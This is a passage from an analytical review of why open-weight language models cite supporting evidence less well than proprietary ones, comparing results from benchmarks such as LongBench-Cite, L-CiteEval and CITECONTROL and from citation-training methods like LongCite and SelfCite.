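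In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found something similar in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, another open-weight model. They prompted the model to give a time span after each sentence that used the recording, with 12.0 to 15.5 seconds as an example of the notation. Of the 120 audio answers that contained a time span, 32 repeated the example, and a program that checked only the notation would accept them.

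Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave at least one valid citation in 82% of its answers about documents, but in only 38% of those about audio and 31% of those about video. For MiniCPM-o 4.5, also open-weight, the figures were 90%, 51% and 85%. Citing time spans in audio and video is therefore harder for some open-weight models than for others.

### The cost of answering and citing together

Writing citations can also make the answer worse. For each of the seven models and five groups of questions in LongBench-Cite, the correctness ratio divides the model's correctness when it writes citations by its correctness when it doesn't. Of the 35 ratios, 27 are below 100%, four are at 100% and four are above it. The lowest is 72%, for GLM-4-9B on DuReader.

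Zhang and colleagues attribute these losses to post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model how to respond to requests. An answer full of sentence numbers differs from the answers a model learned to write at that stage.

A model can avoid the loss by answering first and adding citations afterwards, but its citations may get worse. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with the proprietary GLM-4, its answers did not change, but its citation F1 fell from 65.4 to 57.3. Citing in a separate step therefore does not always improve citations, although it did on WorldSense.

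Yan and colleagues measured a larger loss. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered 72.3% of 300 video questions correctly without citations and 55.3% with them. On the same questions, MiniCPM-o 4.5 fell only from 77.0% to 75.7%, although it lost 5.6 points on audio. Among text models, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron also answer worse when they have to cite.

In the tests by Wan and colleagues, requiring citations raised accuracy for some models and lowered it for others. On Video-MMMU, Qwen3-VL-Thinking improved from 51% to 60% when it had to cite, while the open-weight Molmo2 fell from 50.5% to 44.3%. All the other changes on the two collections were five points or less, which is a handful of answers on a hundred questions. Wan and colleagues suggest that citing can support a model's reasoning on harder questions, but only four of the eight models improved on Video-MMMU.

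Extra structure can lower the accuracy of proprietary models too. In another experiment, Wan and colleagues had Gemini-3-Flash plan its answer as a short program that tied each step to a segment of the video. Across the four versions they tried on WorldSense, the citation score rose by an average of 9.6 points and accuracy fell by an average of 7.4 points.

The loss of accuracy is therefore poor evidence that open-weight models have a format problem that proprietary models don't. A larger loss does not even imply worse citations. On the GovReport summaries, GPT-4o lost far more correctness than GLM-4-9B but cited far better.

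### Enforcing the format

If syntax were the whole problem, enforcing valid syntax should solve it. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) tests this with constrained decoding, which limits the model to tokens that fit a required structure. When a citation was still invalid, the model got up to three retries.

Most responses still cited only a few of the relevant documents. The order of the documents also mattered. On a set of biomedical questions that each came with five documents, 81.8% of responses cited only the first two.

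## Second explanation: open models do not find the evidence

Zhang and colleagues' other explanation, weak evidence search, could account for citations that are poor even when their format is valid.

The best support for this explanation comes from tests that make the search harder without changing the citation notation. Two Llama models cited government reports as well as GPT-4o did in contexts of up to 8,000 tokens, but their citation scores were less than half of GPT-4o's in contexts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. A model that could not write the citation markers would have scored badly at both lengths. But open-weight models also leave out evidence in texts of under 2,000 words, where finding it should be easy, so a failed search cannot explain every poor citation.

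### Missing, partial and irrelevant support

An irrelevant citation is better evidence of a failed search than a missing citation, because the model wrote a valid marker but attached it to the wrong text. (CiteVQA, a benchmark of questions about documents, also separates citations of the wrong page from citations of the wrong element.) Partial support is the hardest to interpret, because the model found at least one of the passages it needed and may have used the others without citing them.

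A correct answer also does not prove that the search succeeded. The model may have learned the answer in training, or it may have found only one of several passages and filled in the rest from memory.

### CITECONTROL: citations for correct answers only

*Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) introduces CITECONTROL, a benchmark that separates bad citations from wrong answers. It defines a citation failure as a correct answer that does not cite all of its evidence, and a response failure as a wrong answer, which better citations could not fix.

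In their example, a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Document 2 states that Kinshasa is the capital, and document 4 reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. The answer needs both documents. Under CITECONTROL's rules, four possible responses would score as follows:

| Answer | Citations | Outcome | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2004 | `[2] [4]` | Complete evidence | 1 |
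| 28 March 2004 | `[3] [4]` | Citation failure | 0.5 |
| 28 March 2004 | `[4]` | Citation failure | 0.5 |
| 1960 | Any | Response failure | Not counted |

A model that can name the capital without the documents can get the date from document 4 alone and not search for document 2, but a reader who doesn't know the capital needs document 2 to check the answer.

Buchmann and Gurevych chose four datasets whose complete evidence is known, so they did not need a judge model. Each question comes with about 20 documents. Recall is the share of the required documents that the model cites, measured only on questions it answered correctly. The scoring program reads only one more citation than the question requires, so citing every document does not help.

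The table shows eight of the 18 models tested. RepliQA questions need one document. MuSiQue questions have two to four steps, each with its own document, and NeoQA questions need two invented news articles.

| Model | Access | MuSiQue questions answered correctly (%) | Recall, RepliQA | Recall, MuSiQue | Recall, NeoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Proprietary | 68.6 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |
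| GPT-5-mini | Proprietary | 64.5 | 99.6 | 80.5 | 91.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Open-weight | 63.8 | 99.6 | 74.2 | 91.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Open-weight | 54.4 | 99.8 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Open-weight | 36.3 | 99.2 | 75.4 | 72.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open-weight | 36.4 | 99.6 | 54.3 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Open-weight | 29.6 | 98.2 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Open-weight | 11.5 | 41.4 | 14.1 | 8.6 |

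Llama-3.1-8B cited evidence as reliably as GPT-5.2 when one document was enough, but it fell almost 33 points behind on MuSiQue, where questions need more than one. Context length can't be the reason, because 20 MuSiQue paragraphs come to only about 1,650 words. The gap was smaller for some other open-weight models. Qwen3-32B came within five points of GPT-5-mini on MuSiQue, and GPT-OSS-120B matched GPT-5-mini on NeoQA.

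Leaving out wrong answers only slightly narrows the gap between Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.2 on MuSiQue, from 35.5 points to 32.7. Qwen3-32B's gap narrows more, from 17.7 to 10.9. The comparison is less exact, though, because each model is now scored on a different set of questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered about half as many questions correctly as GPT-5.2, and these were probably the easier ones, so the true gap may be larger. But its set may also include a larger share of questions that a model can answer from a single document, which would exaggerate the gap.

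### Evidence that models use but do not cite

Almost all the citation failures on MuSiQue were cases of partial support. Llama-3.1-8B gave incomplete evidence for 734 of the roughly 880 questions it answered correctly, GPT-OSS-120B for 825 of about 1,540, and GPT-5.2 for 504 of about 1,660. On average, these 2,063 responses cited at least one document too few, but 87% to 92% of each model's citations were correct. Only one response had no citation, so format failure explains almost none of these cases.

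It is less clear whether a failed search explains this. Models were best at citing the document that contains the answer word for word, and recall dropped sharply for documents earlier in the chain of reasoning. In the coup example, the model would typically leave out document 2. But a model that did not learn the capital in training needs document 2 to identify document 4 as the right one. If it answers correctly, it probably found both documents but cited only one, even though it was prompted to cite every paragraph needed to verify the answer.

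Another result supports the same conclusion. Some NeoQA questions ask for the time between two events, each covered in a separate article. Neither article contains the answer, so the model has to work it out from both. Most models cited more of the evidence for these questions than for NeoQA's multi-step questions, which also need two articles. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that when one document contains the exact answer, models tend to cite it and overlook the other. The Llama models' internal attention also often falls on documents they do not cite.

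The missing documents were not especially hard to find. A small retrieval model, given the question and the correct answer, recovered 70% of MuSiQue's evidence, more than any of the Llama models cited. The comparison favours the retrieval model because it always returned one more document than necessary, while the Llama models usually cited too few.

### Longer contexts

CITECONTROL uses short texts, so it cannot show what happens when the evidence lies in a text of 30,000 tokens. To test longer contexts, Tang and colleagues made a version of L-CiteEval that keeps the same questions but adds more unrelated text. The table gives their results for three of the five tasks, in contexts of up to 8,000 tokens and of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. The answer score is recall for the two question sets and ROUGE-L for GovReport.

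| Task and model | Citation F1, short | Citation F1, long | Answer score, short | Answer score, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 65.7 | 63.8 | 95.7 | 89.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.5 | 49.2 | 89.4 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 | 40.8 | 85.3 | 67.8 |
| **GovReport** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 56.7 | 44.5 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 57.6 | 17.6 | 25.4 | 21.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.1 | 18.5 | 24.3 | 19.3 |
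| **NarrativeQA** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 62.1 | 33.3 | 62.6 | 64.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.2 | 47.5 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0 | 40.3 | 62.0 | 62.6 |

In the 2024 version of their paper, Tang and colleagues write that Llama-3.1-8B lost around 20 points on HotpotQA, but their figures show losses of 11 points for citations and 17.5 for answers. The 2025 version gives a loss of about 10 points.

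On HotpotQA, the longer context lowered Llama-3.1-70B's answer score by four points and its citation score by 18. They write that the longer context hardly affected this model, but that is true only of its answers. This is the clearest case in the table of a search getting harder. The model cited slightly better than GPT-4o with a short context but almost 15 points worse with a long one, even though it still answered most questions.

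Averaged over all five tasks, GPT-4o's lead over Llama-3.1-70B grew from about 5 points in the short contexts to about 13 in the long ones, and its lead over Llama-3.1-8B grew from 18 to 25. The exception was NarrativeQA, which has questions about stories and film scripts, where GPT-4o's citation score almost halved and both Llama models scored higher.

These results make it unlikely that the Llama models couldn't write the markers. They don't rule out format failure altogether, because a model may stop following its instructions as the text gets longer. Counting the missing and malformed citations at each length would show whether this happened.

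### Retrieving the passages first

If searching a long text is the problem, citations should improve when another program does part of the search. Tang and colleagues had a retrieval model pick the 32 chunks that best matched each question, and gave the Llama models only those chunks. On HotpotQA, this cut the average context from about 28,000 tokens to 5,300. Llama-3.1-70B's citation F1 rose from 54.9 to 62.2, about the same as GPT-4o's 61.8 on the full text. Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 40.8 to 49.8.

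The gain was larger on Natural Questions, where a single document holds the answer. Llama-3.1-70B's score rose from 25.1 to 51.6, well above GPT-4o's 36.4. These comparisons are unequal because GPT-4o still had to search the whole text, but they show that Llama-3.1-70B can cite much better than it did with the full text.

Retrieval both shortens the text and narrows the choice of chunks, and either could have helped. Another of their experiments partly separates the two effects by replacing every chunk with a summary, so that the model had just as many chunks to choose from but much less to read. On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-70B's citation F1 rose to 61.0, higher than with retrieval, so length alone seems to matter a good deal. On HotpotQA, the score fell to 47.5 and answer recall dropped from 85 to 59, probably because the summaries had lost details needed to answer the questions.

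The retrieved chunks did not always help the answers. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-70B's answer recall fell by four points while its citations improved.

### All the evidence supplied, little of it cited

The models in these experiments date from 2024. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested newer ones. One of their datasets, MultiHop-RAG, has questions about news that need two to four facts from different articles. They tried two ways of supplying the text:

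- In the long-context condition, the model reads every article that contains a needed fact, plus 20 others. This comes to about 58,000 tokens, with each sentence numbered.
- In the retrieval condition, a retrieval program searches all 609 articles in the collection and passes on the blocks that best match the question.

"Retrieval" in the title means this program, not the model's own search through its context. The program's top ten blocks contained at least one needed fact for 82% of questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%. With ten blocks, the three proprietary models answered 44% to 60% of questions correctly while citing, compared with 78% to 86% in the long-context condition. The long-context condition always included the right articles, so part of the difference comes from the difficulty of finding them among 609 articles.

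The title is therefore fair for answers, but the citations were poor even when the model's input contained all the evidence. In the table, evidence counts as complete only if the response cites every sentence labelled as evidence, and the joint score also requires a correct answer. All figures are percentages from the long-context condition.

| Model | Correct, not asked to cite | Correct, asked to cite | Complete evidence | Joint score |
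|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proprietary (50 questions)** | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 82 | 86 | 36 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 | 82 | 10 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80 | 78 | 40 | 28 |
| **Open-weight (200 questions)** | | | | |
| GLM-5.2 | 88.0 | 88.5 | 35.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.0 | 54.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning (30B) | 75.5 | 48.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

GLM-5.2 did about as well as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and far better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron almost never cited complete evidence. With only 50 questions, the joint scores of 28% are uncertain by about 12 points either way, so small differences between the two groups are not meaningful. But proprietary models often fail to cite all the evidence too. *Ref-Long* (2025), another benchmark for long contexts, also reports significant shortcomings among 13 models, even GPT-4o, at referring to documents in a long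 text.

The measure is also strict. A response scores zero if it cites only three of four required sentences, and it may score zero if it cites a different sentence that states the same fact. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that they assume their labels are complete.

The citation scores from their retrieval condition cannot be compared with these. With four retrieved blocks, GPT-5 had a joint score of 34%, although the retrieval program had found all the evidence for only 14% of the questions, so the scoring must have excluded evidence the model never received.

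### What asking for citations did to the answers

Asking for citations raised GLM-5.2's accuracy by only 0.5 points, but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 21 points and Nemotron's by 27. The two prompts were the same except for the request to cite. Without that request, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron both answered three-quarters of the questions correctly, so they could evidently find enough in 58,000 tokens to answer. A weak search can't explain why they got so many more answers wrong when asked to cite. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the weaker open-weight models have trouble answering and citing at the same time, which is closer to the format explanation than to this one.

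Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the effect depends on the task. Banerjee and colleagues also gave models eleven research papers at a time, asked questions about one of them, and had GPT-5 grade the answers from 0 to 1. On answerable questions, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.70 while citing, compared with 0.76 for GPT-5 and 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another test, with sentences hidden in long books, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on two-step questions rose by almost 24 points when the prompt let it write up to three sentences of reasoning before the answer and citations.

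Citing can also improve answers. In L-CiteEval, Llama-3.1-8B's answer recall on questions about several documents rose from 55.0 without citations to 68.8 with them, and GLM-4-9B's rose from 71.3 to 78.0. Tang and colleagues suggest that looking for evidence acts as an extra reasoning step. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 14-point gain on the news questions fits that idea, though it was measured on only 50 questions.

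### Do open-weight models answer from memory?

Tang and colleagues attribute the poor citations to models answering from memory. In the 2025 version's analysis, they present this as a hypothesis about large models, but in the conclusion they state it as a finding about open-weight models in general.

They infer it mainly from two observations. Larger open-weight models tended to answer better than smaller ones without citing much better, and citation scores did not consistently fall on harder questions. Neither observation shows where an answer came from. The second also applies to GPT-4o, whose answer recall fell from 100 to 19 between the easy and hard questions of NarrativeQA while its citation F1 rose from 41 to 55. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern, so the pattern can't explain why one model cites better than the other.

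A better test is to remove the documents, as Buchmann and Gurevych did for MuSiQue. They scored how well each answer's words matched the correct one. Without documents, Llama-3.3-70B scored 12.0, Qwen3-32B 17.9 and GPT-OSS-120B 24.9, compared with 34.9 for GPT-5-mini and 36.0 for GPT-5.2. The proprietary models could answer more from memory, yet they cited more of the evidence. On MuSiQue, each model also cited better on the questions it could answer without documents, perhaps because those questions are easier in other ways too. Buchmann and Gurevych had expected the opposite. On the datasets that need only one document, the effect varied by model.

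Researchers can also supply documents that contradict what the model has learned. Banerjee and colleagues hid two sentences in a long book, one stating that a character was lactose intolerant and the other that black coffee is brewed in whole milk. A model should conclude that this character cannot drink black coffee if it relies on the text, but not if it relies on memory.

Every model except Gemini 3 Flash was less accurate than on a version in which the second sentence was true. GLM-5.2 lost only 7 points, falling from 79% to 72%. Among the proprietary models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 16 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 12 each. GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron answered only 28% and 12% correctly even when the sentence was true, so their results are weak evidence about memory. Some models do rely on what they already know, but the proprietary models were not consistently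 better at following the text in this test.

The Llama models of 2024 may still have relied on memory in L-CiteEval. To test this, researchers could remove the supporting passages from the benchmark's contexts, much as ContextCite does, and see how often each model still gives the same answer. If the open-weight models kept their answers much more often than GPT-4o did, that would support Tang and colleagues' inference.

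## Third explanation: open models were not trained to cite

A lack of training could cause both faults. A model trained on few answers with citations may neither write the markers correctly nor search for the passages it should cite. Researchers can test this by training a model to cite. If a lack of training is the cause, the model's citations should improve sharply without any increase in its size. Training should help little if the model is too small for the task.

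Zhang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 44,600 examples of cited answers and reached a citation F1 of 72.0 on LongBench-Cite. GPT-4o scored 65.6, and Meta's own version of the 8B model had scored 19.7 with one demonstration in the prompt. Since both 8B models have the same number of parameters, the lower score was not due to a limit on what a model of that size can learn.

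### Building the training examples

Human annotators would have needed a very long time to mark the evidence in tens of thousands of long documents, so Zhang and colleagues had the proprietary GLM-4 do it. They took 50,000 documents from GLM-4's own training texts, including books, academic papers and code, with lengths from 256 to 128,000 tokens. Their method, CoF (short for "coarse to fine"), has four steps:

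1. GLM-4 reads a document and proposes a question about it. In a separate request, it answers the question without citing anything.
2. A program splits the document into 128-token chunks and searches them, using each sentence of the answer as a query. GLM-4 receives the best matches, about 40 chunks in the researchers' tests of the method, along with the question and answer. It divides the answer into statements and cites the chunks that support each one.
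3. The program joins each cited chunk to its neighbours, to complete any broken sentences, and numbers the sentences. GLM-4 picks out the spans that support the statement, such as `[6-8]`, or replies that there are none.
4. The program discards the example if fewer than 20% of the statements have a citation.

GLM-4 writes the answer first because having to cite can make an answer worse. The search that follows means it doesn't have to check the whole document, which can contain a thousand chunks. For the last step, Zhang and colleagues assume that GLM-4 wrote any answer with very few citations partly from memory, which makes false statements more likely.

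They added 76,000 general conversations to the 44,600 examples to preserve the models' other abilities, then trained two base models (models that have had no post-training) on the combined data. Training took 18 hours on 32 processors. The resulting models, LongCite-8B and LongCite-9B, write the answer and its citations in a single pass.

| Model | Citation F1 | Citation length (tokens) | Correctness, asked to cite |
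|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 220 | 69.4 |
| GLM-4 | 65.4 | 169 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, developer's version | 19.7 | 100 | 52.1 |
| LongCite-8B, from the same base model | 72.0 | 85 | 71.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, developer's version | 27.2 | 96 | 62.3 |
| LongCite-9B, from the same base model | 69.2 | 91 | 70.4 |

The trained models' citations were less than half as long as GPT-4o's, so citing more text does not explain their scores. They also cited better than GLM-4, their teacher, and better than the CoF method itself, which scored 65.8 when GLM-4 used it on the benchmark's questions. GovReport was the main exception. LongCite-9B scored 68.2 there, far above the developer's version of the 9B model, but GLM-4 scored higher, partly because it cited longer passages.

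The comparison with GPT-4o is uneven, because GPT-4o was given one demonstration of the notation and the trained models were given thousands. It shows that 8 billion parameters are enough to match GPT-4o on this task, but not that small open-weight models cite better than proprietary ones in general.

### The same answers without the citations

Training on long documents might have improved the models even without citations. Zhang and colleagues tested this with an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient to see what it contributed. They trained the 9B model on the same documents, questions and answers, but deleted the citations and the instruction to cite. They then tested it on LongBench-Chat, using the usual prompt with one demonstration. The table also includes two milder changes to the training data.

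| Training data for the 9B model | Citation recall | Citation precision | Citation F1 | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 57.6 | 78.1 | 63.6 | 67.6 |
| No citations | 7.6 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 57.4 |
| No filter for answers with few citations | 57.4 | 71.2 | 61.2 | 67.4 |
| Citations to separately retrieved sentences | 50.6 | 57.2 | 50.1 | 66.8 |

Without citations in the training data, the model's F1 was 6.3 instead of 63.6, so its ability to cite came almost entirely from the citations rather than from the documents and answers. The developer's version of GLM-4-9B scored 16.7 on the same queries, so training on answers without citations may even make a model less able to learn an unfamiliar notation from one example.

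The ablation provides much less information about evidence search. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model trained without citations always omitted citations or wrote them in the wrong format, so most of the 57-point difference reflects the format.

The last row of the table also suggests that the notation matters. For the examples in that row, the program retrieved single sentences instead of having GLM-4 pick spans out of larger passages. The resulting citations score almost as well as CoF's on the benchmark, but they are strings of scattered numbers such as `[3][7][15]`. The model trained on them lost 13 points, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning from discontinuous numbers.

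*MCite-RL* (2026) reports a similar result for models that answer from documents with images. When the researchers rewarded only the answers during training, citation precision rose slightly and soon levelled off, but when they also rewarded the citations, it kept improving, including on kinds of data not in the training set.

### Training without a proprietary teacher

GLM-4 wrote the questions, answers and citations, so the small models may just have learned a proprietary model's skill. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as distilling proprietary systems into much smaller models, and presents an alternative in which the model checks its own citations.

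Their check uses the same idea as ContextCite, which removes text from the context and measures how the probability of the response changes. For a statement r, a context C and a set of cited sentences E, the reward is:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The first term is high if the cited sentences are sufficient for the model to write the statement, and the second is low if they are necessary. Suppose the probability of a statement is 0.18 given only the cited sentences and 0.02 given everything except them. The reward is log(0.18 ÷ 0.02), or about 2.2. If the model had cited irrelevant sentences, the two probabilities might be 0.01 and 0.20, for a reward of about −3.

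For each statement, Chuang and colleagues had the model write ten alternative lists of citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model to prefer these lists to its original ones, using 2,000 documents and questions. The better lists tended to be slightly longer, so a model could learn to cite more text rather than better text. To prevent this, they padded the shorter lists with nearby sentences. Without the padding, citation F1 on HotpotQA fell from 71.5 to 60.5.

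They first applied the method to LongCite-8B, which scored 73.8 in their own run. Preference training raised the score to 77.9, and then choosing the best of ten lists raised it to 79.1. Claude Citations, a dedicated citation service that Anthropic released in January 2025, scored 81.3 with a much larger model. Its lead came mostly from the Chinese questions in DuReader.

A second experiment is more relevant to capacity because it used only GLM-4's questions, not its answers or citations. Chuang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer the questions and used ContextCite to identify the sentences each statement depended on. Training the model on about 11,000 of these examples raised its citation F1 from 19.7 to 65.7, level with GPT-4o. Preference training brought it to 69.9, and choosing the best of ten citation lists brought it to 71.5.

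The effect of this training on correctness is less clear. Chuang and colleagues list the model's correctness as 71.7 before training and 64.6 after. But Zhang and colleagues had measured the same untrained model at only 52.1 when it had to cite and 60.2 when it didn't. Whether training raised or lowered correctness therefore depends on whose baseline is right.

### Format, search or both

One of Chuang and colleagues' comparisons involved no training. Llama-3.1-8B wrote an answer, ContextCite reran the model with random parts of the context missing, and a program turned the most influential sentences into citations. F1 was 64.3 with 32 reruns per statement and 68.9 with 256. When the same model wrote the citations itself, F1 was 19.7.

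Llama-3.1-8B had therefore drawn on supporting sentences for most of what it wrote, since ContextCite would otherwise have picked out other text. This is strong evidence that the model could find the evidence. But it could not report which sentences it had used. That may take more than correct syntax, since a model can learn to write `[22-23]` without connecting those numbers to the sentences that influenced its output.

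*C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) suggests that one reason is that a marker such as `[3]` is a generic placeholder in the text that models first learn from, and its meaning changes from page to page. The method therefore replaces the model's internal representation of each marker with the average of the representations of the words in the cited document. When about to cite, the model compares its current state with these averages and chooses the closest document. On ALCE, this improved citation quality by an average of 5.8% and correctness by an average of 17.4% over the best earlier trained system.

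Some older models cite much better once they have seen examples of the notation. In *FineRef*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-weight Mistral-Orca-7B on ALCE's ambiguous factual questions. Its citation F1 rose from 5.7 with no demonstrations to 55.6 with two, while its correctness barely changed (39.5 and 40.2). The model must already have been able to find the evidence, because two examples about other questions could not have taught it to.

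Peng and colleagues then trained the model to write a draft, label each citation as correct, unsupported or irrelevant to the question, and write a corrected version. This raised F1 by 29 points to 84.9, compared with 71.9 for the 2023 version of GPT-4. The demonstrations had already shown the model the notation, so much of the gain probably came from choosing better passages. After training, the drafts alone scored 77.4, so the model had learned to cite better at the first attempt as well as to correct its citations.

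*GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two faults more clearly because it scores format separately. Its models must name the document and sentence behind each statement and label the relation between them as quotation, compression or inference. A citation counts only if the document, sentence and label all match the reference.

| Model | Valid format (%) | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
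| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on examples | 99.7 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, also trained with rewards | 99.9 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.7 | 41.2 |
| GLM-4.5 (355B) | 98.6 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (proprietary) | 100 | 42.9 |
| GPT-5 (proprietary) | 99.9 | 17.9 |

Qwen3-8B followed the format perfectly before any training, so its 18-point gain from the examples must have come from something other than learning the format. The obvious explanation is that it got better at finding evidence, but it may also have learned the annotators' habits. GPT-4o drafted the reference labels for both the training and the test questions, and experts then checked them. One annotator might label a sentence as compression where another would label it as inference, and training on 12,540 labelled answers helps a model guess which label the reference uses. Strict scoring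 against these labels may also partly explain GPT-5's very low score.

In *GRACE* (2026), training mainly made citations more complete. The paper's 4-billion-parameter model for Canadian law cited 78.1% of the statutory sections used in the reference answers, compared with 57.9% for the untrained Qwen3-4B. Its precision was slightly lower (85.1% compared with 88.9%). The untrained model mostly cited relevant sections but left many out, much as the models did on CITECONTROL.

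Training can also improve a search through a much larger collection. In *AttriCite*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models a passage from a scientific paper with one reference removed and asked them to find the cited paper using Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic literature. The model could take up to five actions, such as searching, reading a result or making its choice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on only 350 passages. The model made eight attempts at each passage, and training made it more likely to repeat those that ended with the right paper.

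Training raised accuracy on 299 new passages from 49.4% to 59.8%. Choi and colleagues also report that the right paper appeared somewhere in the search results for 58.6% of passages before training and 68.1% after. When the paper appeared, the model chose it 84.2% of the time before training and 87.7% after, so most of the improvement came from better searching.

One passage stated that a model's decision to refuse a harmful request is "mediated by a single direction". The untrained model's searches shifted to the psychology and neuroscience of decision-making, and it never found the source paper. The trained model kept the passage's distinctive words in its query and found the paper immediately.

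This task differs from grounded attribution because the model searches an outside index instead of a supplied text and does not write an answer. The result supports the general point that a small model can learn to search better, but not a particular estimate for LongBench-Cite. *ReCite* (2026) also studied references in academic writing and found that small trained components cited more accurately than much larger general models.

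Training therefore improves both format and search, and how much it improves each depends on what the model could already do. The open-weight models of 2023 and 2024 improved a lot just by learning to write the citation markers. Newer models such as Qwen3-8B could already write them, and improved by citing the right sentences more often.

### Causes, transfer and size

Training improved citation in these experiments, but this does not prove that a lack of training caused the gap. Proprietary models may cite better because they are more capable in general, rather than because their developers trained them to. None of the experiments examined the proprietary models' training data, and Anthropic has not published how it built Claude Citations. The results rule out the explanation that small models cannot learn to cite, but they are only indirect evidence about why the proprietary models were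 ahead in 2024.

Gains can also shrink outside the training domain. Peng and colleagues trained their model on one of ALCE's question sets and tested it on the other:

| Test questions | Untrained, two demonstrations | Trained on the other set | Trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous factual questions | 55.6 | 81.3 | 84.9 |
| "How" and "why" questions from Reddit | 43.3 | 59.1 | 76.3 |

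The model kept almost all of its gain in citation F1 on the factual questions and about half on the Reddit questions. Choi and colleagues' model, trained only on computer science, improved by 11 points on biomedical papers, as much as on computer science papers. These tests changed the topic but not the citation notation. Zhang and colleagues likewise tested LongCite in the notation it was trained on. A model trained to cite sentence spans might therefore still do badly if a user wants page numbers or quotations.

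Size still matters, although its effect varies by task. In Choi and colleagues' test, the open-weight Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters and no special training, found 72.0% of the papers, 12 points more than the trained 4B model and 8 more than the proprietary GPT-5.4-mini. Yet GPT-OSS-20B did no better than Qwen3-4B did before training, despite being five times its size. In Wei and colleagues' test, training mattered more than size, since the trained 8B model beat one with 355 billion parameters. More training data did not close the remaining gap in Choi and colleagues' test. Their model scored 59.0% with 1,000 examples, though they changed other settings at the same time.

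GPT-4o, a proprietary model, also did the scoring in LongBench-Cite, and it might have favoured the style that the trained models learned. To check this, Zhang and colleagues rated 150 answers to the LongBench-Chat queries by hand, with the models' names hidden. They gave GLM-4 a citation F1 of 60.2, LongCite-9B 75.8 and LongCite-8B 82.6. GPT-4o's scores were lower (47.1, 63.6 and 67.4) but in the same order. ALCE's entailment model scored LongCite-9B above LongCite-8B, and both well above GLM-4.

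The lead over GLM-4 therefore does not depend on using GPT-4o as the judge. However, the human raters did not score any open-weight model that had not been trained to cite, so their ratings can't confirm the trained models' very low scores before that training.

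## Fourth explanation: the test itself widens the gap

On questions that need several documents, GLM-4-9B trailed GPT-4o by 33 points of citation F1 in LongBench-Cite but by only 11 in L-CiteEval. The models were the same in both tests, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on how researchers prompt models and how they read and judge their citations. These choices probably account for much of the LongBench-Cite gap for GLM-4-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. They can't account for all of it, because some open-weight models also cite much worse than proprietary ones on tests with simpler notation and no judge model.

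### The same models in two tests

Zhang et al. and Tang et al. tested the same version of GPT-4o and three of the same open-weight models. The table gives citation F1 for multi-document questions and for summaries.

| Model | Questions, LongBench-Cite | Questions, L-CiteEval | Summaries, LongBench-Cite | Summaries, L-CiteEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.4 | 56.1 | 79.8 | 41.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28.6 | 50.7 | 60.7 | 27.9 |
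| GLM-4-9B | 20.1 | 45.1 | 6.3 | 31.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.9 | 41.6 | 16.8 | 20.8 |

On the questions, GPT-4o scored about the same in both tests, while the open-weight models scored 21 to 25 points higher in L-CiteEval. On the summaries, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored about half as much in L-CiteEval as in LongBench-Cite, but GLM-4-9B's score rose from 6.3 to 31.9. A stricter or more lenient judge would normally move all the scores in the same direction. GLM-4-9B could evidently cite sources for a summary much better than its LongBench-Cite score suggests, at least when it only had to write a chunk number.

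The tests differ in many ways at once:

| | LongBench-Cite | L-CiteEval |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of citation | Spans of sentences, such as `[22-23]` | Chunks of 128 tokens, such as `[5]` |
| Other notation | Markers around every statement, and an empty citation where none is needed | None |
| Judge | GPT-4o, with half marks for partial support | A small entailment model, with no half marks |
| Uncited linking sentences | Full marks for recall | No marks |
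| Multi-document questions | 200 from HotpotQA | 240 from HotpotQA and 240 from a similar dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA |
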